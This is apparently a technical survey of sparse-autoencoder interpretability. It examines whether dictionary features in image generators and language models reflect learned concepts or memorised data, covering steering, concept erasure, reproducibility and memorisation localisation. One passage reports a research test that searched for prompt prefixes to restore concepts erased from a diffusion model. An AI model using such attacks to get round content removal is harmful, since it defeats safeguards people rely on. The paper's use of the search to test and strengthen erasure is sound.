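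A more direct experiment would change the training data. Researchers could train a small model on a set with one isolated photograph of a palm and look for a unit that responds only to it. They could then add photographs of many different palms, retrain the model and repeat the search. If the unit's spiky response came from storing the first photograph, the theories of Zhang and colleagues and of Merger and Goldt suggest that copying should decrease and that palms should activate a group of units. If a single unit still responded to palms and the model now drew new ones, that unit would be sharply tuned to the category, and its spiky response would not be a sign of copying.

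## How do sparse dictionary features differ from the units of an image generator?

A single channel in an image generator might respond to trees in some pictures and to lettering in others. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Switching it off would affect both, and neither "trees" nor "lettering" would be a correct label for it. Many researchers have therefore moved from single units to dictionary features, the entries that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses to rebuild a layer's activations.

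### Why one unit serves several concepts

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) attributes polysemantic units to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. The network can do this by giving each concept a direction, a particular combination of activations across many units.

A layer with $d$ units has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Surkov and colleagues cite a result that there are at least $\exp(d\varepsilon^2/8)$ directions of length 1 whose pairwise inner products are at most $\varepsilon$. With 1,280 units and $\varepsilon=0.3$, that is about 1.8 million directions.

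Overlapping directions interfere with each other. If the directions for trees and lettering have an inner product of 0.3, a strong response to trees also registers as a weak response to lettering. This does little harm if most concepts are absent from any one picture. But each unit contributes to many directions, so it is active for many unrelated concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $h$ be the list of activations at one location. The encoder turns it into a longer list $s$ with one number per feature, and the decoder turns $s$ back into an approximation $h'$:

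$$s=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{act}})\big),\qquad h'=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make this loss small:

$$\|h-h'\|^2+\lambda\|s\|_0.$$

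The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is $\lambda$ times the number of active features. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count directly, so some SAEs penalise the sum of the activations instead. The TopK version limits the count to $k$ and needs no penalty. Surkov and colleagues also add a term to train features that have stayed inactive for 10 million examples.

For example, suppose a layer has two units and its dictionary has three features: tree $(0.8,\,0.6)$, dome $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ and window $(-1,\,0)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, the offsets are zero and $k=1$. The last three columns give the encoder's values before TopK.

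| Place | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Tree | Dome | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.02 | 0.70 | −1.70 |
| Dome | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0.56 | 2.00 | −1.60 |
| Window | −2.0 | 0.0 | −1.60 | −1.60 | 2.00 |

Unit 1 is almost equally active for the tree and the dome, so its activation does not distinguish them. TopK keeps only the correct feature in each row. For the tree, the decoder returns 2.02 × (0.8, 0.6), or about (1.62, 1.21), instead of the original (1.7, 1.1). The squared error is 0.02, or 0.5% of the original's squared length.

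### The dictionary comes from a second training run

A unit is part of the model, so everyone who examines the same network finds the same units. A feature also depends on the SAE's training setup, including the dictionary size, the value of $k$, the training examples and the random starting weights.

These choices have a large effect. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that needs only one to four denoising steps. In one block of the network, a dictionary of 640 features with five active at a time explained 56% of the variance in the activations, while one of 5,120 features with 20 active explained 79%.

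The variance that the SAE leaves unexplained can affect the image. When they replaced that block's output with a reconstruction from 5,120 features, ten of them active, the average pixel's colour changed by 65 on a scale that runs to 765. They describe the changes to the pictures as minor. But a concept could lie partly in what the SAE fails to reconstruct, so not finding a feature for it is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

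### Adding and removing features in SDXL Turbo

Image generators are a useful middle case between GAN units and language models, because researchers can change a feature and see what happens to the picture. Surkov and colleagues do this by adding a multiple of the feature's direction $f$ to the activations at chosen locations:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha f.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. This resembles inserting and ablating GAN units, but it changes many units at once. It also avoids adding the SAE's reconstruction error, because the researchers change the original activations rather than the reconstruction.

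The researchers trained their SAEs on pictures from 1.5 million prompts and tested whether features could carry one visual detail from one picture to another. In one example, they used the prompt "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". A segmentation network marked the two animals. The researchers then found features that made up a larger share of the total activation in the pig than in the bunny. They added these to the bunny and subtracted the features typical of the bunny, which produced a blend of the two animals.

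They repeated this for nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 examples of each, and compared features with the neurons inside the same blocks. They measured how much the picture changed and how well it matched the new prompt. For the same amount of change, features gave a better match than neurons in eight of the nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

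The features were also more specific. For each one, the researchers took ten pictures that strongly activated it and used CLIP, a network that compares images and text, to score how similar they were. In one block the average similarity was 0.76 for features, 0.65 for neurons and 0.57 for random pictures. Directions from principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, scored between 0.58 and 0.66. So a feature is a better candidate for a concept than an arbitrary direction, although the advantage over neurons was as small as 0.03 in another block.

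Features also often fail to activate for the concept in their label. For each feature in the first of these blocks, the researchers generated pictures from the 100 prompts that best matched its label. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for a random baseline. Some of the misses may come from poor labels or from pictures that did not follow the prompt.

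A simpler method with no dictionary also worked well. It copied the whole difference in activations from one animal to the other. The features did better in most categories, but controlling a picture through the model's activations evidently doesn't require an SAE.

These tests also don't show whether the model copies what it draws. In the hand-built generator that only stores trees, turning on the switch would move the activations in one consistent direction. An SAE could well find that direction, and adding it to the activations would make stored trees appear.

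### Removing styles and objects

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used features to stop a diffusion model from drawing particular things. Their model was Stable Diffusion v1.5, fine-tuned on 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. They trained one SAE for styles and another for objects, each with 20,480 features, on activations from all 50 denoising steps.

To remove cats, for example, they look for features that are much more active for prompts about cats than for other prompts. Whenever such a feature is more active than usual, they replace its activation $a$ with

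$$a_{\text{new}}=\gamma\,\mu\,a,$$

where $\mu$ is its average activation for cats and $\gamma$ is a negative number. A classifier then judges whether the pictures still show the concept, and whether other styles and objects survive.

| Target | Features changed at each step | Target no longer recognised | Others of the same kind still recognised | Other kind still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
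| One style | 1 | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| One object | 1.9 on average | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

In the last column, the "other kind" is objects when the target is a style, and styles when it is an object.

The intervention is much stronger than ablation, so its results don't establish that the model keeps each style in a single feature. For trees, $\gamma$ was −20. If a tree feature had an average activation of 1 and a current activation of 2, the method would change it to −40, whereas ablation would change it to 0. A change that large could suppress trees even if many other features also helped to draw them. The evidence is better for styles, where $\gamma$ was −1.

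Cywiński and Deja also searched for five-token prompt prefixes that would bring the removed concepts back. Styles mostly did not return. For objects, the attack often succeeded according to the classifier, but the pictures' CLIP similarity to the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240. They explain that the classifier has to guess when the picture contains no object. A search over text embeddings, which recovered memorised photographs after NeMo had pruned the neurons linked to them, would be a harder test.

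Another of their experiments suggests that a missing feature is weak evidence about what the generator has learned. They trained an SAE on prompts covering only 25 of the 50 styles the generator had learned. With this dictionary, the method removed 99.8% of the styles the SAE had seen, but only 51.0% of the others. Failure to find a good feature for one of the unseen styles would therefore reflect the SAE's training data rather than the generator's abilities.

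### Features at different denoising steps

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, labelled features in Stable Diffusion v1.4 much as Bau and colleagues labelled GAN units. They compared each feature's map with labelled regions of the finished picture and kept a label if the IoU was above 0.5. The cut-off for GAN units was 0.05, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the maps and segmentation networks differ.

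They trained separate SAEs for the start, middle and end of denoising. Features from the first step already predicted roughly where objects would appear, with an IoU of about 0.26, when the model's prediction of the final image was still a shapeless blur.

The researchers then tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. In a separate experiment, they added features for a cartoon look, a beach scene or a painting across the whole picture.

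| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Picture closer to the target style |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| End | 23% | 78% |

Guessing would give 25% for the objects. The style test counts any increase in CLIP similarity as a success, however small, so a meaningless change might pass fairly often.

At the end of denoising, the features locate objects very accurately, but changing them does not move the objects, so a feature can track an object's position without controlling it at that step. Someone who tested only the last step might wrongly conclude that these concepts never affect the layout.

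Weaker interventions could explain part of the drop between stages, because the strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 at the start, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. But the interventions in the middle already distorted the pictures, which suggests they were not simply too weak.

Some features seem to reflect the SAE more than the generator. They are active only along an edge or in a corner of the picture, whatever it shows. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that an SAE that has to use $k$ features but cannot find $k$ meaningful ones fills the remaining places with directions that only reduce its error.

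### One dictionary for the whole process

If each step has its own dictionary, we can't directly follow one feature through time. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) instead train a single SAE on the joined activations from six steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Joining them creates a new problem, because most of what is present at one step is still there at the next. A linear formula can predict about two-thirds of the variance at later steps from the step before. An SAE trained on the raw activations would spend much of its dictionary on this repeated content. Yeung and colleagues therefore subtract the predictable part and keep the remainder

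$$r_i=a_i-(W_i a_{i-1}+b_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation at step $i$, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ give the best linear prediction from the previous step. If a tree enters at the third step and then stays, it appears in the raw activations from the third step onwards, but mainly in $r_3$ among the remainders.

The new dictionary explained 31% of the variance in these remainders, compared with 18% for an SAE trained on the raw activations. It explained less of the variance in the raw activations, 47% compared with 58%. Its features also changed over a shorter time. By a measure that does not rely on the linear formula, 59% of them underwent at least three-fifths of their change between one step and the next, compared with 37% for the other dictionary.

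The two dictionaries describe the same activations in the same generator, but they differ because the researchers changed which errors count most. Neither is the true list of the generator's concepts. The first is more useful for finding when something enters a picture, while the second describes more faithfully what is present at each step.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

Repeating an SAE's training from different random weights often produces a different dictionary, which suggests that the features are not simply there to be discovered. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model, and found that different runs shared only 30% of their features. SAEs that penalise total activation were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

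In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens' worth of activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

The study compared two dictionaries by pairing their features one to one to maximise the total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature has a counterpart if it has the same partner in both pairings. It counts as shared only if the cosine similarity is also above 0.7 in both.

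| Type of SAE | Training tokens | Has a counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, limits the number of active features across a whole batch of examples. The ReLU type has no such limit and instead penalises total activation.

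A feature and its counterpart can respond to quite different things. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the small run responded to medical words, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. Yet even the smaller runs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is little evidence that an SAE has found the same features another run would find.

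These figures may be too favourable. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same position number in their dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights, which would make agreement easier. The study also does not compare two full-size runs with each other, so it is unclear how close to 100% the shared figure could get.

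Differences between the features found in separate SAE training runs undermine the claim that a particular feature is the model's own representation of a concept. Intervention results still hold, however. If adding a certain direction to the activations turns a photograph into a cartoon, that direction has this effect on the generator even if the next SAE doesn't contain it.

### Different features in the same subspace

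Two dictionaries can also contain different features that span the same space. Suppose a generator uses the direction $(1,0)$ for "tree" and $(0,1)$ for "leaves". One SAE might learn these two directions, while another might learn "bare tree", which is also $(1,0)$, and "leafy tree", which is $(1,1)$ scaled to length 1. Both dictionaries can describe every combination of trees and leaves, but they share only one direction.

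*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar to explain why runs differ. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, the features that vary between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in small subspaces that do recur. Earlier, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) found that features cover similar spaces even in different language models.

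This is a good reply to the objection that features are noise, but a weaker defence of statements about single features. If only the subspace recurs, the statement "the model has a feature for leafy trees" partly reflects which of several equally good descriptions the SAE happened to learn. Ghosh and colleagues show in a related theorem that more data makes two runs agree only if, among other conditions, all the best solutions contain the same features.

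### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also affects which concepts it contains. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small language model. The smallest had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, which responded to letters, to digits and to strings that encode ordinary text. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, the number of features for a topic is weak evidence of how many concepts the model has for it.

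Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes features that seemed to mark words beginning with a certain letter but failed on some of them. One feature for words beginning with "s" was not active on "short", because a separate feature for "short" encoded that information instead.

The training loss encourages this. Suppose half the trees in the example have leaves. The dictionary with "tree" and "leaves" uses two active features for a leafy tree and one for a bare tree, or 1.5 on average. The dictionary with "leafy tree" and "bare tree" always uses one. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the second has the lower loss, by $0.5\lambda$ per tree, even though it has no feature that is active for every tree.

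Ablation and insertion could then give different impressions. Ablating the "bare tree" feature would not affect leafy trees, because the feature is not active there. Adding its direction to the activations would still add a tree, because the direction represents trees in general. A researcher who relied on ablation might wrongly conclude that the generator has no general way of drawing trees.

More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference. Absorption especially weakens conclusions drawn from a feature being inactive, because the model may still represent the feature's concept.

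### Dictionaries for untrained networks

The most direct challenge to inferring concepts from features comes from untrained networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They scored the features with an automated test in which a language model describes a feature from examples that activate it, then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

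The input text is already structured, and a random network does not erase that structure. The word "tree" produces a similar pattern of activations each time, so an SAE can assign a feature to it. The feature's label would be accurate even though the network had never learned anything about trees.

The same could happen in a text-to-image model. If the denoising network had random weights but the text encoder was still trained, the text embeddings for "tree" and "dome" would still differ, and so would the activations in the cross-attention layers. An SAE might then find a feature that was active for prompts about trees in a network that could not generate a picture of one. Cywiński and Deja partly addressed this by checking whether their chosen features could identify the object in a picture using activations from the half of the computation that receives no prompt. The features did so with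 high accuracy at most steps.

The random-network result therefore means that a convincing label or a high interpretability score is weak evidence on its own. It casts much less doubt on evidence from successful interventions. An untrained image generator produces only noise, so adding a direction to its activations will not make a tree appear. Features from SDXL Turbo and Stable Diffusion pass this intervention test, which features from a random network would fail.

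Even a successful intervention needs comparisons. Researchers could train several SAEs from different random weights, select the tree features in each by the same rule, and test whether ablating them always removes the trees and leaves the buildings in place. If this worked for only some of the SAEs, the result would depend on the training run. Researchers could also ablate the subspace that the tree features of the different SAEs have in common. If trees disappeared more completely than after ablating any single feature, the subspace would describe how the generator draws trees better than any single feature does.

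## Can a dictionary feature show that a language model learned a concept rather than memorised text?

One dictionary feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, is active on both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and images of it. A memorised sentence cannot explain the response to an image, which contains no sentence to match. Features like this are the best evidence that a dictionary feature can correspond to a concept rather than a piece of training text.

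Language models, like image generators, can copy their training data. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) counts a passage as memorised if the model, given its opening, reproduces the rest almost word for word. It contrasts this with knowledge, which appears in many contexts and wordings. By analogy with an image generator that has learned what trees are, a language model has learned a concept if it can use that concept in wordings and situations absent from its training text.

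### Features that respond across languages and images

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found the bridge feature in the largest, which has about 34 million features. To support a label, they ask for evidence that the concept is present whenever the feature is active and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

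For the first test, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations per feature from 0 to 3 for how well the text matched the label. They report that all the texts that strongly activated the feature fitted its label well. Texts that activated it more weakly also included similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions, so the label describes the feature best when it activates strongly.

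The dictionary was trained on text alone, so the link between the bridge's name and its image must come from Claude. But Claude may have learned that link from many captioned pictures of a famous landmark. The bridge is also a single object, so its feature resembles the "concept neurons" for one particular cat more than a unit for trees. Other features are better evidence of a general concept. One is active both on code with security flaws and on abstract discussions of such flaws, which may share almost no wording. Another responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

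Evidence from behaviour supports the same conclusion. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes how strengthening the bridge feature produced a chatbot that always worked the bridge into its answers. However, Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring too much from a feature's existence. They found features related to lying, for example, but knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

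Later work has found more features of this kind. Peng and colleagues reproduce a 2025 example, a feature labelled "Byzantine Empire". The feature is active on English phrases about Constantinople and the Eastern Roman Empire, and on French and Spanish phrases that refer to the empire or emperor "of the East". No single memorised string could account for its activity on all these phrases.

Papers tend to print the features that are easiest to interpret, so these examples don't show how common interpretable features are. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead drew 1,000 features at random from each of several dictionaries for the language model Qwen3.5-9B. For each feature, they looked at ten passages from different documents that strongly activated it. A feature passed if at least six of the ten shared a stable concept or function that no surface rule, such as a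 fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain. In a standard dictionary, only 17.2% passed. Some of the rest may have no clear meaning, so failing the test doesn't necessarily mean that a feature represents a memorised phrase.

A feature that seems to detect changes of plan may only be responding to the word "wait", which often appears when a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. Such a feature may also be active on a request to wait by the entrance, and may miss a change of plan that uses other words.

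A dictionary that describes the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens did better than standard dictionaries, which describe each token separately. In this dictionary, 34.8% of features passed. After the researchers removed the verbal cues, it still found 66% of the changes of plan, compared with under 5% for the token-level dictionaries. The model's activations evidently carried information about the change of plan that the token-level dictionaries mostly failed to capture.

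### Does the model recognise a name or know facts about it?

Some features seem to mark whether a language model can recall anything about a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma 2 for facts about each. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

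They then scored each dictionary feature by

$$s=f_{\text{known}}-f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where each $f$ is the share of those names on which the feature is active. To find features that work for every kind of entity, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. Suppose that a feature is active on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones, but on 40% of known songs and 30% of unknown ones. Its scores are 0.8 and 0.1, so it ranks no higher than 0.1.

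The best feature for known entities is active on "Michael Jordan", and the best one for unknown entities is active on "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguish the film *12 Angry Men* from an invented *20 Angry Men*. The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended. On these titles, the unknown-entity features were more active and the known-entity features less active, although some of the titles may have overlapped with earlier text.

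The features also affect what the model does. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the direction of the unknown-entity feature to its activations, it declined to answer almost every time. Adding the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model made up facts about a player who does not exist. These additions were about twice as large as the activations, so they show what the direction can do more than what it normally does. A gentler intervention, preventing the model's weights from writing to the unknown-entity direction, made refusals much rarer, which is better evidence of the direction's normal role.

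Recognition of this kind seems to involve both learning and recall. The feature works across four types of entity and apparently on new songs, so the model has probably learned a general distinction between names it can recall facts about and names it can't. But nobody can work out a player's date of birth from general rules, so the model must have stored it. The feature's activation on "Michael Jordan" is therefore evidence that the model remembers something about him, but little evidence that it has learned the category "basketball player".

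The feature might also track something simpler, such as how familiar the name is. Names that a model can state facts about usually appear often in its training text, and a misspelling like "Joordan" is rare. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing names that occur often in the training text but never alongside those kinds of facts. If the known-entity feature were active on those names too, it would be tracking familiarity.

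### Passages that the model could have worked out

A model can reproduce a passage from its training text without having memorised it. For example, a model that had learned to count could continue "41, 42, 43" whether or not it had seen that sequence. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, measure the difference between memorising text and learning its rules, using an invented language where they know exactly how much the rules can predict.

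The language has six categories of ten words each. Every sentence contains one word from each of five categories in a fixed order, with a word from the sixth category at either the beginning or the end. This allows $2\times10^6$ sentences. A model that knew the rules perfectly, but remembered no particular sentence, would give each one a probability of 1 in 2 million, which corresponds to

$$\log_2(2\times10^6)\approx 20.9\text{ bits}.$$

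If the model needs fewer bits than this for its training sentences, it must remember something about those particular sentences.

Early in training, all three models moved towards the 20.9-bit level on both training and held-out sentences, so they were learning the categories. After much longer training, the two larger models fell below that level on the training sentences and rose above it on the held-out ones, because they had come to rely more on memory of particular sentences and less on the rules.

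Nobody knows the equivalent of 20.9 bits for ordinary language. Researchers can still compare how easily a model predicts a training passage and a newly written passage that follows the same rules. If the model memorised the training passage, that passage should be much easier to predict.

### Looking for the neurons behind a memorised passage

Memorised text, like a memorised photograph, is hard to trace to particular neurons because nobody knows where the model stores it. One solution is to put some text in a known place. Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, which were too recent for the models to have seen. For each sentence, they chose a small random set of neurons in the feed-forward layers and trained only the weights attached to those neurons until the model could recite the sentence. They then tested whether localisation methods could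 find those neurons.

They also tested about 500 passages that the language model Pythia-6.9B had memorised during ordinary training. For each method, they switched off the 0.5% of neurons it selected in every layer except the lowest. They then measured how many of the next 48 tokens the model still got right when given the correct earlier tokens for each prediction. The table gives the results for this model, with falls in percentage points.

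| Method | Injected neurons found | Fall in accuracy on the chosen passage | Fall on other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 82.3% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 71.0% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Activations | 59.5% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Random neurons | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two best methods learn which small set of neurons the model needs to recite the passage. "Activations" picks neurons with large outputs, and integrated gradients adds up a neuron's influence as its activation rises from zero. For the first column, the injected neurons made up 0.1% of the total, and each method could select 0.5% in each layer.

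All the methods did far better than chance, so they find neurons that matter for reciting the chosen passage. But switching off those neurons also damaged the model's memory of other passages. In GPT2-XL, another language model, neurons selected for one postal address also affected other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are imprecise or the model really uses the same neurons for related passages.

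The second test also cannot show that the passage is gone. The model might still recite it after a different opening, just as image generators still reproduced memorised photographs from new embeddings. The injection test avoids this problem because the researchers chose where to store the text. However, text that a model memorises during ordinary training may not be stored in such a small, separate set of neurons.

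*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing a fact can confirm where a model stores it, using 652 facts known to the language model GPT-J. The paper located each fact with causal tracing. For example, given a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands, the model normally gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original activations at a few layers, and the layers that bring the probability back up are taken to hold the information.

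They also edited each fact at various layers, using a method that changes the weights in much the same way as the one Bau and colleagues used to replace domes in a church generator. If editing worked best where a fact was stored, strong tracing results at a layer should have predicted a successful edit there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

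Part of the reason is probably that the edits worked almost everywhere, with average success above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain. It also makes a successful edit poor evidence of where the fact was, because the new answer can override the old one from many places. Hase and colleagues also designed a version of the editing task that closely matched causal tracing. Tracing predicted success to some extent there, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

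More recent work has not removed the difficulty. *LACUNA* (2026) cites evidence that success in making a model forget something does not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. It also warns that judging one attribution method by whether it finds a fact in the same place as another is circular, because this measures only whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* therefore builds models in which the fact's location is known, down to individual weights.

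### Memorised exceptions that depend on the rule

A model may need its general knowledge to produce something it has memorised. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models on tasks with clear rules and gave 5% of the training questions wrong answers. The models could reproduce those wrong answers only by memorising them.

One task was adding four-digit numbers. The training data might include 3012 + 2473 = 7143, although the true sum is 5485. Every digit of the false answer was wrong, so the model could not produce it by doing part of the addition correctly. At first the model gave the true answer even to these questions, and it began to memorise the false answers only after about 5,000 training steps.

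After the model had memorised wrong answers, signs of the true ones remained inside it. The researchers took the activations at each layer and worked out which answer the model would give if it stopped there. At the second-to-last layer, the first digit of that answer matched the true answer about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

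The other task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". To answer, the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen. If the training answer is wrong, identifying Drew doesn't help, and the model could simply store the whole question with its false answer. But when the researchers removed the information identifying Drew from the model's activations, the model also became worse at giving the memorised answer. The effect was smaller than on ordinary questions but substantial.

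Du and colleagues also compared the circuits, or sets of connections, that the model used for the two kinds of question. The circuit for following the rule appeared to be a subset of the one for memorised exceptions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment on Drew because we would expect some overlap anyway. The circuits link attention heads and feed-forward layers, and a model with eight layers and four heads in each has only 40 of these.

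If this holds for dictionary features, ablation has a further limit. Switching off a feature might stop the model from reciting a memorised passage either because the feature is part of the memory or because it represents a general concept that the recitation depends on. To tell these apart, researchers would also have to test the feature on new questions. The evidence comes from small models trained on artificial tasks, though, and reciting a song lyric may not depend on rules in the way that a false sum does.

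### What happens on unfamiliar text

Dictionary features may also help show where a model's general abilities fail. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on simple stories without spelling mistakes. They counted how many different features became active as they added typos to stories it had not trained on. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active at one layer than with the clean text. The researchers interpret the extra features as spurious concepts.

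They found a similar increase in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. Typos in 5% of the words also lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, from 66.7% to 51.0%.

To combine the signs of unfamiliar text into one number, they use

$$F(x)=\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i},$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is the dictionary's reconstruction and $s$ is the usual reconstruction error. The number $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which it is active. A feature that is active on half the examples adds nothing to the sum. One that is active on only 1% adds about 4.6 for each unit of activation. The small model also gained more from further training on examples with high scores than on those with the lowest scores, so the score seems to pick out text that the model still has something to learn from.

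A simpler explanation could account for at least some of the extra features. A story full of typos contains more different strings than a clean one, so features that respond accurately to unusual strings would also raise the count. In Llama, a typo can also split one word into several tokens, giving features more places to be active. The researchers avoided this splitting in the small model by making every character a token. Comparing the text containing typos with clean text that uses an equally wide range of words would help control for the greater variety of strings.

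### Which inferences carry over from image generators

Text has no independent check like the segmentation network used for generated pictures, because an idea such as a promise may not belong to any particular word. Instead, a feature is usually labelled from the texts that activate it most, as Peng and colleagues describe. If those texts all share a phrase as well as a concept, either could be the right label. To control for this, researchers can choose texts for the concept before looking at the feature, as Ferrando and colleagues did with Wikidata.

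Researchers also usually label a text feature from text the model is reading. In this respect the feature is more like a unit in an image classifier than a tree unit in a generator, and it may not help the model write about the concept.

Ablation can also be used on language models, with the same limit as for memorised photographs. It shows that an output depends on a feature under the prompts tested, but not that the feature stores the output. It may also fail to distinguish a memory from a rule used in recalling it.

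Inserting a feature in new contexts remains the best test, because a result that suits an unfamiliar prompt is hard to explain by recitation. The test needs a comparison with random features of the same strength, which Ferrando and colleagues included. It also needs a search of the training text, since amplifying a feature could make a model recite a memorised paragraph. That search is often impossible. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), full training data are unavailable for most open models, so research on memorisation typically relies on Pythia or GPT-NeoX. Outsiders cannot search the training text of a commercial model such as Claude 3 Sonnet. They can use prompts about events after the training data ended, but the model may still respond with a memorised paragraph.

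A model's activations can represent a concept that no dictionary feature captures well, so a missing feature does not show that the model lacks the concept. About 65% of the features in the largest Claude dictionary were not active once in 10 million tokens, and Templeton and colleagues describe their collection as incomplete. Peng and colleagues report on a study of 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, in which a classifier using dictionary features did no better than one using the activations directly. Testing whether the model can use the concept would be more informative than searching its dictionary.

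Spikiness is not a sign of memorisation in dictionary features, because an SAE's training makes every text, memorised or not, activate only a few of them. Suresh and colleagues used SAEs that let the number of active features vary, but their clean stories were also new to the model. Their experiment therefore compares new text with damaged text and provides little evidence about memorised text. A direct test would compare memorised and unmemorised passages of the same length and type, preferably using the model's own neurons.

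### Testing a feature for legal contracts

Suppose a feature is strongly active on contracts, and a language model labels it "legal contract". Contracts reuse the same clauses, such as the one naming the state whose laws apply, so the feature might respond only to those clauses.

The usual measurements could miss this. If a test collection includes 1,000 contracts, and 900 of them contain one of the standard clauses, a feature that tracks only the clauses would be active on those 900 and nothing else. Everything it detected would be a contract, and it would detect 90% of the contracts. Both figures look good, but the feature would miss all 100 contracts without a standard clause.

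Researchers therefore need texts that separate the possible explanations:

| Text | If it tracks contracts | If it tracks standard clauses | If it tracks legal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary lease | Active | Active | Active |
| A new lease in plain English, without standard clauses | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| The same plain lease in Spanish | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A criminal statute | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
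| A recipe written with phrases from standard clauses | Inactive | Active | Active |

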